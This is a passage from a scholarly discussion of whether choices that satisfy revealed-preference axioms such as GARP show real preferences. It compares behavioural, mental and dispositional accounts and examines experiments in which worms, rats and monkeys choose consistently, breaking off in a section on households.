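On the behavioural account, having a preference is just choosing in a certain pattern. Economists usually trace this idea to Samuelson's 1938 paper, though he may not have intended it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish this idea from the weaker claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still think choices are evidence of something in the chooser's mind, just as tracks in a cloud chamber are evidence of electrons.

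The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Dietrich and List summarize it, two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent. An economist who accepts this has no reason to distinguish the vending-machine shopper from someone who compares the fruit carefully and ends up spending the same amount on each. Economists who hold this view can still believe, outside their work, that shoppers have thoughts and feelings.

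The best argument for the behavioural account is that it lets one theory cover choosers who decide in very different ways. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of a sense of obligation or after long thought, and that psychologists still disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a preference is a pattern in choices, a researcher can identify it without knowing what produces the pattern.

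On this account, the vending-machine shopper has preferences, and the person in Rubinstein and Salant's example prefers misery. Guzmán's participants prefer some answers to others, but no lives depended on their answers, so the pattern doesn't show which outcome they would bring about. It is less clear whether the generator has preferences. Thoma defines preferring one option to another as actually choosing it, or as being someone who would. The generator's record shows a consistent pattern, but before it draws, there is usually no particular bundle that it would choose.

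The account makes the last premise true by definition, so the conclusion that a chooser has preferences adds nothing to the fact that its choices are consistent. Rubinstein and Salant illustrate this with a robot that receives a list of options and returns one of them. Saying that its choices fit a ranking means only that the result doesn't depend on how someone divides up the task. Suppose a robot takes A when offered A, B and C together, but takes B when offered only A and B. If it first declines C and then chooses between the other two, it ends up with B instead of A. A robot without this flaw is more predictable, but Rubinstein and Salant say that its consistency has no mental meaning.

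### Choices without beliefs

The main objection to the behavioural account is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has made this objection since 2000, and Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, gives the example of Tony and Vincent, who have opposite preferences but both go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but believes it is closed.

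A false belief can also lead to consistent choices. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. If Sam kept making this mistake and bought the green paste instead of ham at many different prices, the purchases could satisfy GARP, and a researcher who knew the paste was wasabi would conclude that Sam loves wasabi. That conclusion would stop predicting Sam's purchases once Sam learned the truth.

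The researcher could try to find out what Sam believes, but inferring beliefs from behaviour requires knowing preferences. Unless Sam dislikes wasabi, eating the paste is not evidence that Sam thinks it is avocado. Guala calls this a circle with no satisfactory way out for someone who wants to define both beliefs and preferences in terms of behaviour. Samuelson's theory avoided the problem by assuming that consumers know exactly what they are buying.

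Hausman concludes that a preference is a mental state, and *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) describes what kind. A preference is an evaluation because it ranks alternatives and influences choice. It is comparative because, unlike a wish, it sets one alternative against another. It is subjective because it concerns the alternatives as the person understands them. It is total because it covers everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. Beliefs, constraints and preferences together determine what the person does.

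People can have preferences in this sense between things they could never choose between. Voters choose only how to vote, but the preference that explains the vote is about who wins. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. Both players like it best when they both pick the first action, second best when they both pick the second, and least when they differ. Each player's choices can reveal a wish to match the other. But neither player can choose between matching on the first action and matching on the second, so their choices in the game don't reveal which they prefer.

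Dietrich and List have a more general argument that preferences are real mental states. They observe that the best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of preferences. They say that researchers in any normal science provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists accept quarks. So if economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences as real. If a state motivates an agent's actions, Dietrich and List take that as a sign that the state is mental.

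On Hausman's account, passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having preferences. The axioms describe an idealized chooser, but people with incomplete or intransitive preferences still have preferences. The vending-machine shopper prefers the bundles they buy only if the equal split reflects some comparison of bundles, and the purchases would be the same either way. Dietrich and List's argument doesn't support attributing preferences to the generator, because the best theory of the generator is its own code, which contains a record of purchases and a procedure for checking it, but no ranking.

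Rubinstein and Salant take mental preferences to reflect well-being, so for them the person who chooses misery really prefers happiness. Hausman thinks people can prefer what is worse for them, so on his account someone who seeks misery as a penance, and considers it the best option overall, prefers misery. But if someone chooses misery because a fault keeps their evaluations from guiding their choices, they prefer happiness and their choices misrepresent that preference.

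Guzmán's participants ranked outcomes by how right they were. Hausman would call this a partial ranking, like ranking holidays by how much one would enjoy them. Guzmán and colleagues describe a fisherman who has a sick brother and feels it would be right to steal three of a neighbour's ten fish. What he does will also depend on his hunger and his fear of retaliation. His judgment of what is right matches his preference only if nothing else matters to him.

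### Preference as a disposition

Guala argues that preferences are dispositions, or standing tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. They lead to choices in combination with beliefs, and many different mechanisms can produce them. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an icicle is fragile for a different physical reason. Guala compares preference to force in physics, since gravity and electromagnetism both involve forces but each needs its own theory. Similarly, a person and a committee can both have preferences, although human psychology explains only the person's.

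Guala argues mainly that economists already use the concept this way. They explain choices by preferences and beliefs together, which the behavioural account can't accommodate, and they apply the theory to choosers without human minds. Dietrich and List could reach much the same result by calling any state that plays the right role mental. Guala objects that if "mental" means so little, it is hard to see why economists have argued about it for so long. Behavioural economists want to know how human psychology shapes preferences, and a definition that ignores the underlying mechanism doesn't help with that.

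The philosopher Christopher Clarke's view is on the border between the dispositional and behavioural accounts. As Beck describes it, saying that someone prefers X to Y means only that they would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. Like Guala, Clarke can therefore ascribe preferences that nobody has yet acted on. But Clarke's definition mentions only choices and circumstances, not the state that produces the choices.

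On Guala's account, what someone prefers depends on how their beliefs affect their choices. If the vending-machine shopper learns that the second machine now contains wax oranges and still puts half their money into it, their disposition concerns machines rather than fruit. If the person who chooses misery buys whisky because they wrongly believe each time that it will cheer them up, they are disposed to choose what they think will make them happy, so they prefer happiness. If they know the whisky will make them miserable and buy it anyway, they prefer misery.

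Guzmán's participants gave civilians' lives less weight after reading that the civilians had supported the war, so they clearly had a belief-dependent disposition to judge outcomes right or wrong. That disposition would be a preference between those outcomes only if the participants also tended to act on it.

The generator is the hardest case for this account. It starts with no tendency to buy one bundle instead of another, only a tendency to avoid contradicting its earlier purchases, each of which can rule out some later ones. It's hard to say that it acquires preferences by accident, as someone might who picks a café at random on their first day in a new town and goes back every morning, because the generator doesn't keep to its habits. If the same budget came up twice, it could buy two very different bundles, since they would cost the same and count as tied under GARP.

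### Thoma's reply, and two answers to it

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that researchers need to know something about what choosers believe, but only to describe the options correctly. If Tony thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, his options are Bella Napoli and going without pizza. If Sam thinks the paste is avocado, Sam chose avocado. Once the researcher has described the options this way, preference can still be just a pattern in choices.

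Beck quotes two conditions that Thoma sets for these descriptions. The descriptions must agree with what the chooser believes about the options, and they must include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. The second condition needs some limit. If the presence of a particular alternative counted as such a feature, any choices could satisfy the axioms, as they could under other unlimited redescriptions.

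Hausman answers that this defence gives up what made the behavioural account attractive. Under it, Tony and Vincent make different choices, because one believed he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio when he chose Bella Napoli and the other believed he could not. Nobody can tell these choices apart by watching them. To find out what Tony and Vincent believe, a researcher must also assume something about their preferences in the mental sense. Hausman allows that economists might leave that task to others.

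Hausman also objects to defining preference as choice. If a preference is an actual choice, someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade can't prefer the toast. If it is a hypothetical choice, it is only a prediction of a choice. That prediction is true now because the person is disposed to choose the toast if they believe they face that choice. Hausman says a disposition that depends on belief in this way is a mental preference. His disagreement with Guala here is partly about words, because Guala accepts the disposition and denies only that it has to be mental.

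Beck objects to Thoma's second condition. The features of a drink that would change someone's choice might be its taste and caffeine content, but not the colour of the cup. The person also cares about these features, so a researcher who follows the condition is in effect collecting information about the person's motives. Thoma could reply that the researcher can find the relevant features by changing one at a time and watching the choices, without asking why they matter. That would keep the method behavioural, but it wouldn't answer Beck's question of why these features belong in the description and others don't.

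### Whether preferences cause choices

Economists often cite preferences as causes of choices. If preferences are patterns in choices, this seems to mean that the choices cause themselves. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, concludes that behaviourists must deny that preferences play a causal role in explaining action.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has tried to avoid this consequence by using the interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Beck considers a person who chooses coffee over tea and also chooses a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. On the behavioural account, the preference for coffee is just the choice of coffee, so it can explain the choice of coin toss only if the first choice causes the second. But if someone pushed the person's hand towards the tea and changed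 nothing else about them, the person would presumably still pick the coin toss for coffee, because both choices come from the same underlying source.

This argument works for people but not for the generator, whose earlier purchases affect its later ones. In the example above, changing the recorded first purchase to 2 apples and 6 oranges would make the generator accept bundles it would otherwise have rejected. Edits like this therefore distinguish a chooser whose choices express a standing preference from one that only avoids contradictions.

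Vredenburgh's second option is to read claims about preferences as claims about what someone chooses in a given context. Choices do change with context, but Beck replies that the context must then include the chooser's expectations, which brings back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to leave out. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't take place, while Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if others did, and Beck says the behavioural account has no simple explanation of why regret is evidence of this.

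Thoma also objects to the mental account. Someone drinks coffee on Monday because they like the taste, and tea on Tuesday because they have an important meeting and want to stay calm. For a single ranking to account for both choices, its options have to be very specific, such as coffee on a day without an important meeting. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards such specific options. On Monday, the person wanted coffee and didn't think about meetings. If mental preferences have to be this detailed, even people who choose sensibly and consistently will often lack them.

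Hausman replies that researchers can refine the options as far as a problem requires and treat the rest as a simplification. He adds that observed choices are no more detailed than the attitudes, since observers see only coffee one day and tea the next. Beck suggests that the preference could be the whole mechanism that would have responded to a meeting, even if the person isn't aware of most of it.

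Beck's suggestion also shows that a utility function can fit the observed choices and still misdescribe the mechanism behind them. Suppose a researcher observes this person only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observed choice, but the mechanism would lead the person to choose tea before a meeting. Passing a test therefore supports a claim about someone's dispositions only for circumstances like those in the test.

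In 2018 the philosopher Erik Angner argued that people could hardly ever carry out the weighing of considerations that Hausman's account seemed to require. Hausman answers that a total evaluation need not be careful. It may rest on a whim or on ignorance, as long as no other evaluation competes to determine the choice. He agrees that nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything, since that would take more thought than anyone is capable of. But he regards economists' assumption that people have one as a reasonable simplification when the options are few and the context is limited, such as in a choice between a few cars. A person who passes a test with two goods has given some evidence of orderly evaluations of those goods.

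Hausman makes a larger concession to Guala. He accepts that one can ascribe preferences, understood as belief-dependent dispositions, to committees, animals and robots, although these preferences will have different causes from human ones. He therefore now describes the mental account as an account of human preferences only. The two now largely agree about non-human choosers. Whether an animal or a machine has preferences depends on whether it has the relevant dispositions, and one that lacks beliefs may not have them.

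### Evidence besides a pass

A researcher who holds the behavioural account needs only more choices, provided the test is hard enough that an agent could fail it. Some of these choices should be made in new circumstances, because someone who has always chosen coffee may choose tea before a meeting. The researcher also needs to know which options the pattern concerns. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile and chooses A. An observer might conclude that they prefer candidate A, when they always take the top file. Reversing the pile would reveal this, because they would then choose B.

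For the dispositional account, the most useful evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. The researcher could offer the same budget twice, since someone with a settled preference should usually choose similar bundles and the generator often won't. The researcher could also replace the oranges with wax ones, and tell the vending-machine shopper, to see whether the shopper's spending depends on the oranges being real. If a chooser can see its earlier choices, the researcher could delete or alter them and see whether its later choices change. A preference that exists independently of the record should persist after these changes.

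On the mental account, researchers need evidence besides choices. Dietrich and List mention verbal reports, physiological measurements and brain data. They also quote the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 observation that expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, like choices, are evidence of what people value. Complaints would make it easy to identify someone who always buys the most miserable bundle. Researchers can usually assume that people evaluate things. On Hausman's original view, they would first need evidence that another kind of chooser can evaluate anything, and consistent purchases alone aren't enough to show this.

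The researchers in Guzmán's experiment could also have asked participants which outcome they would bring about in each of the 21 scenarios if the decision were theirs, which would have helped to separate rightness from preference. Each person's two sets of answers might both satisfy GARP but fit different rankings. The ranking by rightness would then not be the person's preferences in Hausman's sense.

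## Animals that pass: worms and monkeys

Animals can't tell a researcher what they like, so evidence that they have preferences has to come from their behaviour and nervous systems. Worms, rats and monkeys have all made choices that fit a utility function. The case for preferences is much stronger for the monkeys than for the worms, partly because researchers tested the same two monkeys for months but each worm only once.

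### Swallows as money

The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria. Katzen and colleagues offered it *Comamonas*, on which worms grow quickly, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp held each worm by its middle where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one of the two bacteria. The worm's head was free and swung from side to side as it does in crawling, so the mouth kept passing from one stream to the other. Worms swallow by contracting the throat, and electrodes recorded each contraction while a video showed which stream the mouth was in.

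Swallows took the place of money, and the price of a food, in swallows per bacterium, was 1/d, where d is the density of the bacteria. This assumes every swallow takes in the same volume of liquid. Suppose the better food has a density of 2 and the poorer food a density of 1. By making all its swallows in one food, a worm gets either 2 units of the better food or 1 unit of the poorer one. If it splits its swallows evenly, it gets 1 unit of the better food and half a unit of the poorer one. These bundles lie on a straight budget line. Diluting one food tilts the line, and diluting both equally moves it inwards, as a cut in income would.

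The researchers could not fix how many times a worm swallowed, so they used the share of its swallows made in each food. This treats every worm as having the same budget, but worms swallow faster when food is denser, so a worm's real budget depended on the density of the food available. Worms still faced a trade-off, because they could not swallow from both streams at once.

Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms across seven pairs of food densities, each with a different price ratio. About half of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. The rest had eaten only standard laboratory bacteria. Each worm was given only one pair of densities, for 12 minutes, because its choices might have changed as it filled up.

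Both the trained and the untrained worms made a larger share of their swallows in the better food as it became relatively denser. At equal densities both groups favoured the better food, the trained worms more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, the worms made most of their swallows in the poorer one. The researchers calculated each group's average bundle at each of the seven price ratios and found no violation of GARP in these averages. To check whether chance variation had hidden a violation, they simulated 100 million data sets with the scatter they had measured and found no violations in any of them.

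### What the averages can show

The test was easy to pass. In the researchers' simulations, a chooser who picked a random point on each of the seven budget lines passed 87% of the time. Someone who at first thought a maximizer and a random chooser equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a maximizer only from 50% to about 53% after a pass. The test was easy partly because it had so few lines and partly because two of them lay close to the axis for the poorer food. Katzen and colleagues had included those two to show that a high enough price could drive worms away from the better food.

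Even 87% is too low a benchmark for these data, because it describes a single random chooser and each data point is an average of about 15 worms. If many worms divided their swallows at random, their average choices would fit a utility function, as the average purchases of Becker's consumers do. Averages of 15 such worms would therefore pass more often than a single random chooser. The worms' response to price is better evidence against random choice. If they had ignored price, the average share of swallows in the better food would have been about the same at every price ratio, and differences as large as those observed would arise by chance less than once in 10³³ experiments.

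Katzen and colleagues therefore turned to a harder test, the 11 budgets that Harbaugh and colleagues had used with children. In their simulations, a random chooser passes it only 6% of the time. (The benchmark for the children was 2%, but there the random choosers picked from short lists of bundles instead of a continuous line.)

However, no worm was tested on the 11 budgets. The researchers fitted a curve to the average shares at the seven price ratios, used it to predict the shares at the price ratios of the 11 budgets, and tested the predicted choices. The predictions contained no violation, and when the researchers added noise, at least 98% of the simulated sets still passed. These predictions rest on the assumption that the share depends only on the ratio of the two densities. The researchers couldn't check this, because the experiment used only one pair of densities at each ratio. The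 6% benchmark shows how demanding the test would have been for real worms, but predicting that they would pass is much weaker evidence than observing them pass.

Each worm chose only once, so no individual worm could have failed either test. The consistency was in the combined choices of about a hundred worms. They belonged to one laboratory strain and grew up under the same conditions, so their average is probably a better guide to the individual than an average of unrelated people would be. But the average doesn't show that any one worm would choose consistently if it faced all seven pairs of densities.

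Earlier experiments on the same species give some reason for doubt. Katzen and colleagues cite a study in which worms chose between pairs of attractive odours, and their choices were mostly transitive but with many exceptions. In another study, adding a third option usually did not change the choice between the first two, but again there were many exceptions.

### A steering rule that always passes

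The worms would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets if they never gave a food a smaller share of their swallows when it became cheaper relative to the other. Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two goods, any chooser who follows this simple rule passes.

The $10 budgets at prices (2, 1) and (1, 2) illustrate the proof. The budget lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ oranges, so a violation requires buying at least 3⅓ apples when they cost $2 each and at most 3⅓ when they cost $1. That means spending at least two thirds of the money on apples at the higher price and at most one third at the lower price. Someone who never cuts the share of their money they spend on a fruit when it becomes cheaper can't do this.

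The same reasoning applies to any two budget lines that cross. Suppose the worm faces two such lines, A and B, and the better food is relatively cheaper on B.

1. Because the lines cross, a worm that made all its swallows in the better food would get more of it on B than on A.
2. The amount it actually gets is this maximum times the share of its swallows that it makes in the better food.
3. Under the rule, the share on B is at least as large as the share on A. So if the worm gets any of the better food on A, it gets more on B.
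4. A violation requires the reverse. The bundle on A would have to contain at least as much of the better food as the crossing point does, and the bundle on B at most as much.

This rules out every violation, because budget lines that don't cross can't produce one, and with two goods, checking pairs of choices is enough.

Two shoppers from earlier sections follow the rule. The vending-machine shopper's shares never change. The person who always buys three times as many of the cheaper fruit spends 40% of the money on apples when they are expensive and 60% when they are cheap. But a chooser can pass without following the rule. Someone who always buys equal numbers of apples and oranges would buy 3⅓ of each on both budgets, so the share spent on apples would fall from two thirds to one third as they became cheaper. The two purchases can't conflict because they are the same bundle. Katzen and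 colleagues also reproduce the choices of a person in an earlier experiment who broke the rule but had no violations.

The fitted curve rises steadily with the relative density of the better food, and the proof shows that any such curve passes on any set of budgets. The worms' success on the 11 predicted budgets was therefore guaranteed unless the added noise produced a violation. The experiment's real finding about consistency is that the share rose with relative density across the seven ratios.

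A worm could follow the rule without comparing bundles. The worms swallowed at nearly the same rate in both streams, so the share depended on how long the head stayed in each, which depended on how far it swung to each side. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons shorten swings towards the less attractive stream and others lengthen swings towards the more attractive one. If these effects change steadily with the difference between the streams, so does the share. They have not yet tested this model. They suggest that the worm's strategy may be an adaptation for maximizing utility with limited computing power. It might equally be an adaptation for staying where there is more food, with consistency as a by-product.

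### The referees' objections

In a review published with the paper, a referee for the journal *eLife* proposed an even simpler explanation. Perhaps both foods give off the same attractive odour, the better food gives off more of it, and the worm turns towards the stronger smell. Such a worm would not be making trade-offs between two goods, as a shopper does between apples and oranges.

In reply, Katzen and colleagues analysed the vapours from the bacteria and found that three of the five main compounds came only from the poorer food, which also released more of the known attractants. They also compared worms raised on each food. The two groups swallowed equally fast in their familiar food, and more slowly in the unfamiliar one. If the foods differed only in the strength of one smell, the equal rates would suggest that the smells were equally strong, and then neither food could have been unfamiliar.

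The referee recommended publication but still thought the simpler explanation was possible. Passing GARP doesn't show which explanation is right. If the worm's share of swallows rises with the relative strength of a single smell, and that smell gets stronger with density, then the worm passes GARP by following the steering rule.

Another referee objected that the theory assumes rational agents, which worms presumably are not. Katzen and colleagues answered that they don't assume rationality but use GARP as a "litmus test" for utility maximization. The same referee pointed out that people in these experiments pick a bundle once, while a worm builds up its bundle through many small movements and may develop a taste for one food along the way. Katzen and colleagues replied that consumption in the classical theory is a rate over time, so the worms fit the theory more closely than people choosing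 from a list do. They also addressed the worry that worms don't know their budget, saying that people don't need to know theirs either, since a budget only has to force a trade-off.

These replies justify applying the test to worms by showing how little it assumes about awareness, mechanism or how the nervous system represents the goods. For the same reason, the test can't reveal much about what goes on inside a chooser.

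### What the worms might be maximizing

Katzen and colleagues say that GARP cannot identify what the worms maximize, but their data rule out some candidates. A worm that maximized its intake of the better food would eat only that food at every price ratio. One that maximized total intake would stay in the denser stream and have no preference at equal densities. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one. If growth potential is this rate times density, a worm that maximized it would eat only the better food until the poorer one was about 1.16 times as dense, and then switch completely. The real worms ate some of both foods at every ratio and favoured the better food at equal densities. The researchers conclude that the worms are probably not maximizing fitness, at least through food intake alone.

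They offer several reasons why worms might mix their foods. The two kinds of bacteria may contain different nutrients, or a worm may benefit from checking the other stream in case something better turns up. The worm may also be unable to reverse a swing of its head quickly enough to stay on one side. Trained worms came close to eating only the better food when it was ten times as dense, so the clamp and the swinging head did not prevent strongly one-sided choices. But if mechanical limits explain some of the mixing, the utility function that fits the choices partly describes how the worm can move its head.

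The researchers fitted a function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = [β × q₁^ρ + (1 − β) × q₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of the better and the poorer food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how easily one food replaces the other. When ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes. With equal weights and a positive ρ, the function ranks bundles as aʳ + bʳ did in the worked example for Afriat's theorem. The function closely matched the average choices, and both β and ρ were higher for the trained worms.

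A signal in the worm's nervous system that tracked this function would be better evidence that the worm computes something like utility. Katzen and colleagues recorded from a sensory neuron called AWC, which belongs to one of 12 pairs that respond to food. Activating it artificially cuts head swings short. They switched the liquid at the worm's nose between the two foods every two seconds, at each of the seven price ratios. AWC became more active when the poorer food replaced the better one, even at equal density, and training strengthened this response. But the strength of the response did not track the utility of the chosen bundle, the share of swallows in the better food, or any of 18 other measures related to value. The response was strongest when the foods were about equally dense, and the researchers suggest that AWC signals differences in quality, which matter most when the foods differ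 little in density.

This is only weak evidence that the worm has no utility signal. Other neurons may carry one, or several may carry it jointly. The correlations also rest on seven data points, so a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

Katzen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the worms maximize subjective value, because "it is reasonable to maximize only what is valued". This claim is the last premise of the argument from consistent choices to preferences. The vending-machine shopper is a counterexample, since their purchases maximize a utility function whether or not they value the bundles they buy. In the exchange with the referees, Katzen and colleagues define welfare as the fulfilment of subjective preferences, which they say can diverge from fitness, as when a worm keeps to a familiar food that is worse for it. This explains what they mean by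 value, but it doesn't show that the worms value anything.

Their evidence about learning is more persuasive. In studies they review, newly hatched worms gather equally in the two foods, and a difference develops over about a day. Worms with a mutation that impairs feeding are more strongly drawn than normal worms to the better of two *E. coli* strains that probably smell alike, which suggests that the effects of eating shape the choice. Other experimenters reversed a food preference by pairing the less preferred food with cocaine or methamphetamine. In Katzen and colleagues' own experiments, a day with both foods strengthened the preference for the better one in normal worms, but not in mutants with very low levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards.

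These findings suggest that a worm's attraction to a food depends on what happened when it ate that food before, which is closer to valuing the food than a fixed reflex would be. Katzen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may instead have worked through exposure alone, making the worms more sensitive to one food and less responsive to the other without their associating either with a reward.

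### Rats with a budget

From the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio gave rats a test much closer to a shopper's, with a limited number of lever presses to divide between two drinks, such as root beer and quinine solution. They used *compensated* price changes, in which the experimenter alters the prices and adjusts the budget so that the animal can just afford what it bought before. Suppose a rat with 10 presses takes 4 servings of root beer and 2 of quinine when root beer costs 2 presses and quinine 1. The prices are then swapped and the rat gets 8 presses, just enough to buy the same drinks. If it now took 2 root beers and 3 quinines, it would violate the weak axiom, because it could have bought those drinks before with only 7 of its 10 presses. To be consistent, it must take at least 4 root beers. *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles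 of revealed preference theory* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) reports that the rats' choices between the two drinks fitted convex indifference curves. An *indifference curve* joins bundles that a chooser ranks equally, and a convex one goes with a shift towards whichever drink has become cheaper. In 1991 Battalio, Kagel and a colleague also reported finding a Giffen good, one that a chooser buys less of when its price falls. A rat that does this breaks the worms' steering rule but can still satisfy GARP, because a price cut also leaves it with more to spend.

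### Monkeys with two juices

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested two rhesus monkeys on most days for several months. On each trial, a monkey saw two bundles on a touchscreen. Both bundles contained the same two drinks, usually blackcurrant juice and one other, and the height of a bar showed the amount of each. The monkey touched one bundle and received both drinks in it, half a second apart.

In this experiment, the researchers kept one bundle fixed and varied the amount of one drink in the other until the monkey picked each bundle half the time. There were no prices or budgets. Finding one point of indifference took 80 choices, and they found 921 points. They joined points of equal rank to draw the monkeys' indifference curves. The slope of a curve is the rate at which the monkey would exchange one drink for the other. For instance, one monkey gave up about 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant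 juice for 0.1 of grape juice, so it valued grape juice about twice as much.

The curves did not cross, as they would have if the ranking had been inconsistent. They also changed in ways that a ranking of drinks would explain. After drinking 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice, the monkeys would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. When a bundle contained more lemon juice, which they apparently disliked, they needed extra blackcurrant juice to make up for it. The researchers also used the curves to predict 228 new indifference points, with an average error of only 0.02 to 0.04 millilitres.

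The monkeys sometimes contradicted themselves from one trial to the next. The researchers therefore counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey chose it more often than the alternative, and checked these majority choices for contradictions. In their strictest test of transitivity, the monkeys picked the bundle that transitivity ranked lower in between 0.4% and 8.5% of trials on average, while choosing at random would give 50%. A version of the efficiency index adapted to these choices ranged from 0.83 to 1. When the researchers added a third bundle, the monkeys still chose the original favourite most often. The monkeys' consistency is statistical, like the worms', but each monkey's figures come from its own choices.

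Capuchin monkeys have shown similar consistency in a different kind of test. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested five monkeys individually, varying the amounts they offered of three foods. In one session, a piece of cheerios was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple to the monkey, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 rice krispies. If these values were consistent, a piece of cheerios should have been worth about 2.2 rice krispies (0.9 × 2.4), which is what the researchers measured. The values were consistent in 23 of 24 sessions.

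The capuchins then learned to exchange three kinds of token for the same three foods and chose between tokens. Their choices were still transitive wherever the researchers could measure all the values, but the preferred food in each pair was now worth more of the other food than before. In about half the sessions, the monkey always chose the same token from at least one pair, so the researchers couldn't calculate an exchange rate for that pair. The capuchins' order of preference was therefore more stable than the rates at which they traded one food for another, which depended on whether they chose between foods or tokens.

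The rhesus monkeys' long practice may have helped form the preferences that the experiment measured. In an early test, an inexperienced monkey's indifference curves depended on which end of the curve the researchers started from, but later checks in experienced monkeys found no such difference. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a parallel study with people, describes a continuing debate about whether people have preferences before they choose or construct them as they choose, and uses the word "revealed" for both. If the monkeys acquired their ranking during the experiment, its consistency shows what they preferred by the end, but not necessarily at the start.

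### Neurons that follow the curves

In later experiments with the same kind of choice, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2019) looked for neural activity that matched the monkeys' indifference curves. They recorded from 694 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to rewards, and 441 of these changed their activity during the task.

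A neuron that signals how much a monkey values a whole bundle should respond equally to any two bundles on the same curve. Its response should also either increase or decrease as the curves get higher. Some neurons did this. In one example, the monkey was indifferent between a bundle with 0.8 millilitres of blackcurrant juice and one with 0.3 millilitres each of blackcurrant and grape, and the neuron responded similarly to both. Neurons also responded more strongly to a bundle on a higher curve than to one on a lower curve, even when the bundle on the higher curve contained less of one juice. A neuron that tracked the amount of only one juice would not behave this way. Other neurons responded to only one of the juices, but their combined activity followed the curves.

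The researchers selected these neurons using statistical tests for this pattern, so we would expect the neurons to show it. The stronger evidence is that the signals also passed tests on data not used to fit them, and predicted which bundle the monkey would choose. Recordings alone can't show that the signals cause the choices, but they count against a steering rule like the worm's as a full explanation, because that rule needs no signal that stays the same when a bundle's juices change but its rank does not.

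### What each account concludes

On the behavioural account, the two rhesus monkeys have preferences between drinks, provided that choosing a bundle more often than the alternative counts as preferring it. The required pattern has so far appeared only in averages across worms, not in any single worm. Researchers could test the same worm on several pairs of food densities, letting it get hungry again between tests. If it followed the steering rule each time, it would satisfy GARP, and the behavioural account would give no reason to say that the monkeys have preferences but the worm doesn't.

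On the dispositional account, the mechanism matters less than what the disposition concerns and whether anything like a belief guides it. The worm has a standing tendency to spend more time in one stream than in another, but this tendency may have nothing to do with food. In a video that Katzen and colleagues published with their paper, neither stream contains bacteria, yet the worm favours the one containing potassium sorbate, a chemical that attracts worms. Perhaps the worm is only disposed to follow smells, as the vending-machine shopper may be disposed only to feed money into machines.

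Or perhaps the worm is more like Sam, who ate wasabi because he thought it was avocado. Katzen and colleagues cite experiments in which worms came to avoid an attractive odour after encountering it without food. If a worm's response to a smell depends on whether the smell came with food before, the worm has something that plays part of the role of a belief, and its tendency concerns food as well as smells. On Guala's account, this would be a reason to credit it with a simple preference for one food over another. It would not show that the worm ranks mixtures of the two, since the steering rule can produce the mixtures it eats without any such ranking. The monkeys' dispositions are easier to interpret because the monkeys chose between whole bundles and valued grape juice less after drinking a lot of it.

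On the mental account, researchers need evidence that the animal evaluates its options. The monkeys' orbitofrontal signals are the kind of brain data that Dietrich and List would count as evidence, and few people doubted that monkeys evaluate food in the first place. It is less clear that a monkey's ranking of juices is a total evaluation in Hausman's sense, and Hausman now reserves the mental account for people.

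The strongest evidence of evaluation in the worm is that it learns from eating. The worm's pass on GARP adds little, because the steering rule would explain that result. Neurons whose activity followed the worm's indifference curves, as some of the monkeys' neurons did, would be better evidence. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers can now record from much of its brain at once, so they could look for such a signal far more thoroughly than in a monkey.

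## Households, markets and other groups

The fourth premise of the argument from consistent choices to preferences is that the regularity comes from a single chooser. A family's shopping or a country's consumption results from more than one person's choices, so passing GARP might reflect a preference of the group, of its members or of neither. GARP does little to distinguish these possibilities because it tests the totals, which can be consistent when the individuals' choices are not, and inconsistent when they are.

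### Adding up two shoppers

Suppose Nina likes only apples, Omar likes only oranges, and the couple has $20 a week between them. In the first week apples cost $2 and oranges $1. Nina has $18 and buys 9 apples, and Omar has $2 and buys 2 oranges, so the couple's bundle is (9, 2). The next week the two prices are swapped, and so are the amounts Nina and Omar have to spend. Nina buys 2 apples with her $2 and Omar buys 9 oranges with his $18, so the couple's bundle is (2, 9).

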